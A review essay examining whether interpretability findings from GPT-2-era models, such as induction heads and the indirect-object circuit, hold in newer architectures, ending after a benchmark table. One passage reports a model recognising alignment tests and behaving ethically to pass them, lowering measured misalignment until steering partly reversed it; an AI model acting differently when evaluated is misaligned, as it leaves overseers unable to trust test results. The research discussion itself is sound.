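# Do interpretability findings from GPT-2-era models hold for current language models?

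## How GPT-2-era models are built, what was found in them, and what has changed since

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Engineers don't write the procedure that the weights carry out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure by working out which parts of a network do what and how they combine to produce a given output. Much of what they know comes from a few small models built like GPT-2, which OpenAI described in 2019. Developers have since changed several parts of that design.

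Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) treat this as the question of universality in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. If different models form similar mechanisms, work on small models transfers to large ones that nobody has examined. If they don't, researchers have to do a significant amount of separate work for every model and task. A finding may also carry over only in part. A newer model may contain a component with the same function but in a different layer, form it at a different point in training, or connect it to different components, so it is worth checking which parts of each finding still hold.

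### The models that researchers share

Working out how a network produces one behaviour is slow, but it goes faster when several groups study the same network and can build on the parts others have already identified. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, compared such detailed studies of a single model to the use of model organisms in biology, where work on one species leads to discoveries about others. The comparison is still only a hope for language models. Biologists could check that fruit flies share a lot of machinery with other animals, and later findings have to show whether GPT-2 shares its mechanisms with other language models.

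GPT-2 small became a standard research model partly by accident. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model, for fear of malicious use, and publish a much smaller one. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) lists four sizes of GPT-2, from 12 layers to 48. The smallest takes up about half a gigabyte at ordinary precision, so a researcher can run it many thousands of times on modest hardware, disabling a different part each time. GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), became the usual choice for work on factual knowledge.

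GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, was attractive to researchers because its training data, a large collection of English text called the Pile, was public. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) observed in *Pythia* that researchers studying how a model's knowledge relates to its training data relied heavily on GPT-J and a handful of other models. But those models lacked frequent checkpoints, the saved copies that let researchers examine a network partway through training.

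Biderman and colleagues built Pythia to fill that gap. The suite has 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One model of each size was trained on the Pile and another on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. All the models in a set were trained on the same data in the same order. The developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model, ten from the first 512 training steps and the rest at even intervals, whereas GPT-2 comes with a single checkpoint. They also kept the design constant across sizes, although they expected this to reduce performance somewhat, so that any difference between a small and a large Pythia model would come only from size.

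### One token through GPT-2 small

We can follow the last token, "to", of the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" through GPT-2. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, a documentation page for the most widely used implementation, lists a default configuration of 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer, a width of 768 and at most 1,024 positions.

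The network stores one vector of 768 numbers for every vocabulary entry and another for every position. For token $t_i$ at position $i$ it adds the two:

$$x_i = W_E[t_i] + W_P[i]$$

This sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Training sets the position vectors like any other weights, so researchers call them learned absolute positions. Because the stream contains position information, a later component can match on it or copy it to another token, just as it can with a word's identity.

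Each layer then makes two additions, one from attention and one from an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each token separately):

$$y_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x))_i, \qquad x_i' = y_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(y_i))$$

LN is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each, so that every sublayer receives inputs of a similar size.

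Attention is the only place where information moves between tokens. Write $\hat{x}_i$ for the normalised stream at position $i$. One head computes a query, a key and a value for each token, each with 64 numbers (768 divided by 12), and leaving out bias terms it does the following:

$$q_i = \hat{x}_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = \hat{x}_j W_K, \qquad v_j = \hat{x}_j W_V$$

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{64})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{64})}, \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

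The weights $A_{ij}$ are positive, add up to one, and cover only the current token and earlier ones. If a head's query at "to" matches the key at "Mary", the head puts most of its weight on "Mary" and writes a transformed copy of the information at that token into the stream at "to". Two matrix products therefore describe a head. $W_Q W_K^\top$ determines where it attends, and $W_V W_O$ determines what it then writes. In GPT-2, each head has its own four matrices, an arrangement called multi-head attention (MHA).

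The MLP in each layer has 3,072 neurons. One neuron compares the normalised stream with an input direction and writes along an output direction:

$$a = \mathrm{GELU}(\hat{y}_i \cdot w_{\mathrm{in}} + b), \qquad \text{contribution to the stream} = a\, w_{\mathrm{out}}$$

GELU multiplies a number $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged and large negative ones come out near zero, so a neuron is roughly either on or off. A researcher can therefore ask which texts turn it on.

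After the twelfth layer, the network applies one more LayerNorm and multiplies the result by an unembedding matrix, which in GPT-2 is the transpose of the token table $W_E$. This gives a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 possible next tokens. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and "Mary" should have one of the highest.

These tables, matrices and biases contain about 124 million parameters in total. Radford and colleagues reported 117 million for this model, and people still cite both numbers.

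### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test whether a component affects a model's output by altering the component and measuring the output again, because observing where an attention head attends shows only a correlation.

Ablation removes a component's output. The crude version replaces it with zeros. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, probably because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers rely on the component's average output as a kind of constant. They used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference texts. If those texts have the same grammar but different names, mean ablation removes information about which name a head was carrying while preserving the information that it was carrying a name. Even an average can be a value the network never produces. For example, Rai and colleagues describe outputs that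 lie on a circle, whose mean is the empty centre. Resampling avoids this problem by substituting the component's output on another real text.

Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another. In the clean run, the prompt is "The capital city of France is" and the model predicts "Paris". In the corrupt run, the prompt names Italy instead and the model predicts "Rome". In the patch run, the researcher uses the Italy prompt again but overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run. If "Paris" becomes much more likely, that activation carried enough of the relevant information to restore the answer. Copying an activation from the corrupt run into the clean one tests whether the component is necessary for the answer. The two tests can give different results when several components perform the same function, since any one of them may be sufficient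 and none necessary.

The measure of success also affects the result. Many studies use the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one, because it cancels out the effect of components that raise both scores.

### Induction heads

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by a test that researchers can apply to any transformer, including GPT-2 and nearly all of its successors. They feed the model a random sequence of tokens, so that the head cannot rely on familiar phrases, and then repeat the sequence. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying).

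The mechanism requires two heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains the tokens "D", "urs", "ley" and later another "D". In an earlier layer, a previous-token head writes into the stream at "urs" that the token before it was "D". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "D" forms a query that matches this information, attends to "urs", and raises the logit for "urs". A one-layer model has no earlier head to provide this information, and the Anthropic team had found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones.

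Olsson and colleagues then proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens better than earlier ones, and measured it as the loss (the prediction error) at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. Across 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, they found that induction heads form early in training, within a short window visible as a bump in the training loss. Most of the in-context learning appears in the same window. When they changed the architecture to shift when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement shifted to match.

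Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as weaker for larger models. For small models without MLPs, they had strong causal evidence, because ablating induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning rested on correlation, with the same curves continuing smoothly from small models to large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) has since tested newer models by ablation. Zeroing all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a synthetic sequence task and severely hurt a model of 3 billion, while zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. This is causal evidence at a larger scale, but it covers only one artificial task, and zeroing heads is the kind of ablation most likely to disrupt other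 computations in the model.

### The indirect object identification circuit

Olsson and colleagues studied one kind of head across many models, while Wang and colleagues tried to find everything in GPT-2 small involved in one task, indirect object identification (IOI). In the sentence about the store, the task is to predict "Mary", the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. Across 100,000 examples made from 15 templates, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

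They looked for a circuit, a set of components, with their connections, that together produce the behaviour. To find it they worked backwards from the output with path patching, a variant of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. They arrived at 26 attention heads in 7 classes, and the main line of the circuit runs as follows:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads, fed by previous-token heads, do the same job by another route.
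2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pick up this signal and pass it into the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
3. The name-mover heads attend to the name that remains, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

A sixth class, the negative name-mover heads, writes against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads make the prediction less confident, which limits the loss when the model is wrong. They found the remaining class, the backup name movers, when they ablated all three main name-mover heads at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads took over the copying. They suspect this happens because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. If that is right, a model trained without dropout should compensate less, and the same circuit search would return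 a different list of heads.

With everything outside the circuit replaced by averages, the 26 heads reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads affected the two similarly, but a greedy search found sets whose removal left their logit differences 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the original effect. So the circuit can do most of the task, but the full model also uses components that the circuit leaves out. The MLPs may be among them. The study left them untouched, although disabling all of them after the first layer made the task impossible.

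Some details of the circuit are closely tied to GPT-2. The S-inhibition heads pass on both which name and which position to avoid, and the position matters more. A head in GPT-2 can copy a position because the residual stream contains position vectors, but Wang and colleagues say they had no time to check whether the duplicate-token heads really do copy from those vectors. They also took a first look at GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers instead of 12. They again found a small set of heads that acts directly on the output, but some of those heads don't attend to the two names.

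### Factual recall and causal tracing

The IOI task gives the answer in the prompt. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", the answer "Seattle" has to come from the weights, and Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where in GPT-2 XL it comes from. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with noise as the corruption. They first run the prompt normally. Then they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, "The Space Needle", so that the model probably gets the answer wrong. In the last run they keep the noise and restore one hidden state, at one token and one layer, to its clean value. For the correct answer $o$, the indirect effect of a state $h$ is the probability it wins back:

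$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{\text{noise, clean } h}(o) - P_{\text{noise}}(o)$$

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states just before the output also had strong effects, as expected, because the model has already computed the answer by then. The strong effect at the earlier site was a new finding. When Meng and colleagues restored the contributions of MLPs and attention separately at that site, the MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6.

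They supported this by restoring a clean state while keeping that token's MLPs frozen at their corrupted values. The states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, but freezing attention instead caused no such loss, so early states seem to help mainly through the MLPs above them. Meng and colleagues therefore hypothesized that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it, which attention in higher layers carries to the end of the prompt.

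To test the hypothesis they edited a fact in a single MLP. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the MLP's second matrix $W$ as a store that returns a value for each key. The key $k_*$ is the pattern of neuron activity at the subject's last token, and the value $v_*$ is an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. The edited matrix satisfies $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ and otherwise disturbs the stored associations as little as possible:

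$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

Here $C$ summarises how keys vary over ordinary text and $\Lambda$ is the correction that $v_*$ requires. On a standard set of 10,000 edits, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after. This shows that a mid-layer MLP can store a fact. It is weaker evidence that the model originally stored the fact there, because ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6% on the same measure.

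### What has changed

Raschka (2025), in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, an overview that he has kept up to date since, was struck by how similar recent open models still are to GPT-2. They still have a residual stream to which attention and feed-forward layers add their outputs in turn. The differences lie inside those layers:

- Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys according to position, in place of adding a position vector to the stream.
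- Grouped-query attention (GQA) lets several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory.
- In a gated MLP, usually of the kind called SwiGLU, each neuron multiplies two projections of its input.
- RMSNorm, a simpler relative of LayerNorm, has largely replaced it, and some models also normalise queries and keys.
- A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces one MLP with many, of which a router picks a few for each token.
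- Some models restrict attention in most layers to a window of recent tokens: 1,024 of them in five out of every six layers of Google's Gemma 3.

The table compares GPT-2 small and Pythia with four newer model families: Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek V3, and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3.

| Model | Position encoding | MLP type | Key-value sharing | Normalisation | Experts |
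|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned absolute | GELU, ungated | None (MHA) | LayerNorm before each sublayer | None |
| Pythia | RoPE | GELU, ungated | None (MHA) | LayerNorm | None |
| Llama 3 | RoPE | SwiGLU | GQA | RMSNorm | None |
| OLMo 2 | RoPE | SwiGLU | None at first; GQA in the later 32B model | RMSNorm after each sublayer, and on queries and keys | None |
| Qwen3 | RoPE | SwiGLU | GQA | RMSNorm, also on queries and keys | None in six models; MoE in two |
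| DeepSeek V3 | RoPE | SwiGLU | Compressed keys and values | RMSNorm | 8 chosen from 256 per token, plus 1 always active |

Training has also changed. GPT-2 and Pythia were trained only to predict the next token. Developers now usually add post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or, in a reasoning model, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Models with the same architecture can therefore behave very differently, as DeepSeek V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 do.

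Language models moved away from GPT-2's design gradually. GPT-J and Pythia, two of the older standard research models, already use rotary position encodings. They also run each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so the MLP, unlike GPT-2's, does not receive the output of the attention heads in its own layer. Pythia otherwise stays close to GPT-2's design. Its 160-million-parameter model has the same 12 layers, 12 heads and width of 768 as GPT-2 small, and the same number of parameters outside the embeddings (85,056,000). A finding that holds in both models therefore holds across a change in position encoding, layer layout and training data. That does not show whether it holds in models with gated MLPs, shared keys and values, or a router.

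## The case that the main findings carry over to newer models

The main reason to expect findings from older models to hold in newer ones is that all language models learn to predict the next token of human text, which poses much the same problems whatever the architecture. Names and phrases recur, for example, so a model that can look up what followed a word last time will predict better than one that can't. If a mechanism lowers prediction error in GPT-2, it should lower it in Llama too, and training should tend to produce it in both.

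Olah and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea in 2020, based on their work on image-recognition networks. Their idea, which they called universality, is that networks that learn similar tasks form similar features and circuits. In a passage quoted in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025), they wrote that if universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of features and look for its entries in every model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that developers stopped changing them every year. They also allowed for cases in between, where some lessons transfer and researchers have to learn others from scratch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still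 classes universality as a hypothesis.

Another reason to expect the findings to carry over is that newer transformers keep the residual stream and still move information between tokens only through attention. Gated MLPs and experts process one token at a time, so an induction head in a newer transformer still has to get information about previous tokens from an earlier attention head.

Scale may also help findings carry over. Trott points to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which predicts that larger models with more training data represent things in increasingly similar ways. If so, today's large models would resemble one another, but not necessarily GPT-2 small, since they could converge on a solution that a small model lacks the capacity to implement.

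### What counts as the same mechanism

Suppose a researcher finds that head 4 in layer 3 of one model attends to the previous token. Nobody should expect head 4 in layer 3 of another model to do so, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott therefore separates five respects in which mechanisms in two models might correspond:

- **Function.** Components in both models do the same job, wherever they are.
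- **Position.** They are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- **Development.** They form after a similar amount of training.
- **Relation.** They connect to other components in similar ways, as induction heads depend on previous-token heads.
- **Configuration.** They occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

Trott regards agreement in function as the minimum, and probably the only kind that is strictly necessary. Agreement in the other respects strengthens the case that two circuits are alike. Agreement in position also makes a component much quicker to find in a new model. If only the function carries over, a researcher can run the same test and expect to find the component, but has to search the whole model for it.

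Induction heads do well by this standard. Trott cites earlier work showing that they recur in models of many sizes, form at similar times during training, depend on previous-token heads and tend to sit at similar relative depths. He suggests two reasons. First, their job is defined in terms of tokens, which the model processes directly, rather than a human concept such as grammatical gender. Second, looking up earlier sequences directly improves next-token prediction. These reasons make induction heads a favourable example, and a mechanism further from the training objective might carry over less well.

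### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott tested two of the five respects, development and position, on heads that attend to the previous token. He used Pythia models of 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each of which has nine versions that differ only in the random seed. That makes 36 training runs. He gave each model sentences from ten English stories at 16 points in training and measured how much attention each head paid to the token just before the current one. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, with $A_{ij}$ the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, a head's score is

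$$R = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_{i,\,i-1}$$

A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1.

Strong previous-token attention appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the top head's score across all runs. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same model size and 0.95 for two models of different sizes. In larger models, the score started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher values.

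The layer in which the heads formed was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, Trott found some tendency for middle layers to score highest, but little other consistency.

The agreement in timing is less precise than the correlations suggest. Pythia's early checkpoints come at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, so heads that formed a few hundred steps apart in two models could appear to have formed at the same time. All 36 runs also used the same architecture and training data, and Trott presents the comparison as an easy test that any theory of transfer should pass. He measured only where the heads attend, and testing whether they do the same job in each model would require ablation.

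The layer in which a mechanism forms can vary a great deal between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Xu (2026), *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model of GPT-2's design six times on short stories mixed with a task of recalling a codeword from earlier in the text. In one run, four heads in the first of the eight layers did the recall, and zeroing them reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%. In the other five runs, the heads that Xu's method picked out were all in the last three layers. So if a mechanism appears in a different layer of a newer model, the new architecture need not be the cause.

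In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked the circuits for four tasks, including IOI, through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion training tokens, and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion. Later in training, heads sometimes lost their roles and others took over, but the overall algorithm for IOI, which they analysed in detail, stayed the same. The algorithm was also similar across model sizes, although larger models used more components.

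A head's function is worth stating precisely because the same function can help with a task in one model and hurt in another. The negative name-mover heads in GPT-2 lower the score of the correct name, while Tigges and colleagues found that heads of this kind in Pythia lower the score of the wrong name. In both models, the heads suppress a repeated word that the network already predicts strongly.

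### Induction heads outside the Pythia family

To test whether a mechanism survives a change of architecture, which the Pythia results can't show, Xu compared Pythia 1B with two Llama-style models from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo 1B is dense, meaning that every token passes through all of its weights. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model with 64 experts in each layer. Only 8 of them are active for any one token, so each token uses about 1 billion of the model's 7 billion parameters.

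Xu built 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens in which a random pair A B appears once and A appears again at the end, so the correct prediction is B. He looked for heads that attend from the final A to the earlier B at least 50 times as strongly as uniform attention would. He zeroed these heads together and counted how often the model still ranked B first. As a control, he zeroed the same number of other heads in the same layers.

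| Model | Induction heads found | Correct before ablation | After zeroing them | After zeroing control heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

In all three models, three or four heads account for nearly all of the behaviour, though the models rarely show it. OLMo 1B predicted the right token in 20 of the 2,000 sequences, and ablation reduced that to one. Guessing at random among the roughly 9,900 tokens that Xu drew from would succeed about once in 10,000 tries, so 20 successes are far above chance. But the ablations would be more convincing evidence that the models need these heads if the models could usually do the task.

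The contrast is weakest for OLMoE. Zeroing its induction heads lowered accuracy by 4.80 percentage points, and zeroing four control heads lowered it by 3.50. Xu suggests that the layers involved contain other heads that contribute to induction. Chance may also contribute, since each control in the table is a single random draw. Xu later repeated the controls with eight more draws each, using a looser threshold that selects more heads. OLMoE's accuracy averaged 6.73% across these draws, above its starting accuracy, which suggests that the 1.30% in the original control was unusually low. Pythia 1B's accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. Removing random heads can evidently raise accuracy on this task to several times its starting level, and Xu could not find out why.

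Tests on ordinary text give better evidence for OLMoE. Xu tested it on web text, only at positions where the next token had occurred earlier. At those positions, zeroing the four induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as zeroing control heads.

He also tested whether induction heads depend on information from previous-token heads. Zeroing the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads reduced induction to 0% in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and to 0.30% in OLMoE, as expected if they do. The evidence is clearest in Pythia 1B, where the two groups have no heads in common. In the other two models the groups partly overlap, so some of the effect comes from removing induction heads directly. The control figures are also identical to those for the smaller groups of induction heads, so they may not be a matched comparison for eight or nine heads.

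Xu reports that both kinds of head formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training in all three models. The models differ mainly in how many heads perform induction. Two heads account for nearly all of it in OLMo 1B, whereas accuracy in Pythia 1B reached zero only after Xu removed eleven.

### A model that shares keys and values

None of these experiments shows whether the findings hold under grouped-query attention. Pythia gives every head its own keys and values, so the results from Trott and from Tigges and colleagues can't show the effect of this change. Xu doesn't say whether OLMo 1B and OLMoE use grouped-query attention. The first models in the later OLMo 2 family still used full multi-head attention, so OLMo 1B probably does too.

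Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, uses grouped-query attention. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) surveyed all 208 of its query heads, 8 in each of 26 layers. They first measured how strongly each head attends from one vocabulary item to another, averaged over a large body of text. They used these averages to predict the head's output in a particular passage, then measured how much its real output differed from the prediction. A large difference means that the head is responding to something specific to the passage, as an induction head does when a phrase recurs.

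The model's strongest induction head, with a score of 0.94, came third in this ranking. Three weaker induction heads, with scores between 0.33 and 0.37, were also in the top fifteen. On individual occurrences of words in ordinary text, the strongest induction head was among the least active, ranking 203rd out of 208. Adler and colleagues found that GPT-2's induction heads are also mostly inactive until something repeats. Heads with the right attention pattern therefore form in a model with shared keys and values. The survey doesn't include ablations of these heads, so it can't show how much Gemma depends on them.

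The same paper has causal evidence from Gemma for a different kind of head. In 2024 Todd and colleagues identified ten heads in GPT-J whose outputs represent the task shown by a prompt's examples. If the prompt gives several countries with their capitals, these heads produce a vector, called a function vector, that makes the model name capitals when it is added to a prompt with no examples. Adler and colleagues used Todd's method to choose ten heads in Gemma-2-2B and injected their outputs. Gemma then gave the right answer for 90% of capitals, 80% of past tenses and 79% of antonyms, though it did much worse on some other tasks. The mechanism does more than copy text, and it appears in both the older GPT-J and Gemma, which uses grouped-query attention.

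GPT-2 small is the exception. When Adler and colleagues injected a slightly different version of the vector for the capitals task, with each head's average output subtracted, GPT-2 named a capital city for all 120 countries, but the correct one for only one country. A researcher who had studied only GPT-2 could have concluded that these vectors carry a category of answer and can't make a model give the right one.

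### Models without attention

A language model that isn't a transformer is a more demanding test of universality. Mamba is a state-space model and has no attention heads. At each token, every layer updates a state that summarises the text so far, and a short convolution mixes the token with the few before it.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba with Pythia-160M, which has the same tokenizer and training data. Mamba has no attention heads to match with Pythia's, so they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. People can interpret many of these features. The researchers ran both models on a million tokens of web text and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most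 strongly.

The average correlation between matching SAE features in Pythia and Mamba was 0.74. For comparison, two Pythia models trained from different seeds gave 0.76, and two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model gave 0.81. By this measure, replacing attention altogether made hardly more difference than changing the random seed. Individual neurons, however, showed almost no correspondence between Pythia and Mamba. Matching features also tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers usually had its match near layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

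The 0.74 probably overstates the similarity somewhat, for two reasons. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates for its best match. More importantly, the closest matches were mostly features that respond to a single token, such as a particular suffix or punctuation mark. Such features are useful to any model with the same tokenizer. Features for more complicated patterns usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

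They also found an induction circuit in Mamba with a structure much like the transformer's. One difference is that Mamba often uses its convolution to write information about a token into its state at the next position. The convolution seems to do the job of a previous-token head, so the function carries over even though GPT-2 has no such component.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) is less encouraging. It reports an activation similarity of 0.78 between Mamba and a transformer, but a functional similarity of only 0.23, and classes 5% of features as transferable. These results are compatible with the 2024 study, because its correlations measure only when features respond. Features can respond to the same text in two models while later layers use them for different things.

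### Tasks that combine several mechanisms

Most of this evidence concerns attention to the previous token and simple copying. Tasks such as IOI, which need several kinds of head working together, are a harder test of the universality claim, and the results on them are mixed. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested the same three models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, on four such tasks. For IOI, he used attention patterns to look for four of the head types known from GPT-2, then replaced the outputs of the heads of each type with their averages. The table shows the resulting change, in percentage points, in how often the model ranked the correct name first.

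| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B (90.4% before) | OLMo 1B (87.8% before) | OLMoE 1B-7B (58.6% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |

A different type of head matters most in each model. Xu concludes that the procedure for finding circuits carries over but the circuits don't, and that researchers should work out the circuit separately in each model.

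GPT-2 small might not pass this test either, which gives defenders of universality a reasonable reply. Ablating its three main name-mover heads barely lowered the logit difference, because backup heads took over. Judged by that small effect, name movers would hardly count as part of GPT-2 small's own circuit. A small effect can mean either that a model doesn't use a type of head or that it has backups.

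Some of Xu's other measurements support this reading. Ablating the name-mover heads in Pythia 1B slightly improved its accuracy. But ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 53 points, compared with 33 for the S-inhibition heads alone, and the model then favored the wrong name. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads barely changed how often the correct name came first, but it cut that name's average lead over the other from 3.95 logits to 0.95. So heads that attend to the repeated name affect the choice between names in all three models. The same types of head recur, but the models differ in how much they depend on any one of them.

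The difference between models is harder to dismiss for previous-token heads. Removing them nearly eliminates the behaviour in Pythia 1B but improves accuracy in OLMoE. Part of that improvement may have little to do with choosing between names, because OLMoE often ranks some other word above both, and removing the heads could make this happen less often. Even if so, the heads seem less necessary in OLMoE than in Pythia.

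Xu's findings on the older models also disagree with earlier work. Tigges and colleagues traced individual connections between components in Pythia and found that name-mover heads were among the main contributors to IOI. Xu removed whole heads and found no such contribution in Pythia 1B. He also reports that a GPT-2 of 124 million parameters fails at IOI, preferring the correct name in only 57% of prompts, whereas the GPT-2 small that Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied almost always preferred it. In his companion paper, the model of that size is a reproduction of GPT-2 trained on different text, which may explain the gap. If so, the ability to do the task depends on more than the architecture.

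The other three tasks varied just as much. In one, the model must complete a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In Pythia 1B, ablating five heads that attend to the starting year lowered the score by 69 points. In OLMo 1B, none of Xu's group ablations lowered the score by even one point, although the model's preference for valid years weakened. None of the four tasks tests how a model recalls facts from its weights.

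Xu had only one training run of each model. In his own 51-million-parameter model, changing the seed alone moved a mechanism from the first layer to the last few, so some of the differences between Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE may be due to variation between runs. Testing this would require training each architecture several times at the billion-parameter scale and running the same ablations on every copy.

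## The case for moving to current models and the case for keeping the old ones

Researchers can't work out the circuits of every model separately, so they have to choose which ones to study. Some argue that they should move from GPT-2 and Pythia to models closer to those people now use, while others argue that the old models remain useful because researchers already know so much about them.

### Why some researchers have moved on

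The case for moving to current models starts from the purpose of the research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists goals such as monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, changing their internal mechanisms, and predicting how they will act in new situations. Few people worry about what GPT-2 might do, so an analysis of it serves these goals only if some of the findings carry over to the systems in use.

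Some of the behaviours that concern safety researchers don't occur in GPT-2, which only continues text. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 strategy statement from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives an example. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. Subtracting a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations partly removed the effect, and the rate rose to about 8%.

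Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that real examples of once-hypothetical safety concerns were starting to appear. He wants interpretability researchers to do "model biology" on these examples to find out whether people should worry.

GPT-2 small also fails at much simpler tasks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested four models on the same tasks without worked examples and measured how often each answered correctly.

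| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 92% | 99% | 83% | 71% |
| Multiple choice, with the answer in the prompt | 6% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Addition | 0% | 37% | 65% | 96% |
| Subtraction | 10% | 29% | 43% | 88% |
| School science questions, easy | 3% | 73% | 79% | 93% |
| School science questions, hard | 3% | 58% | 59% | 79% |

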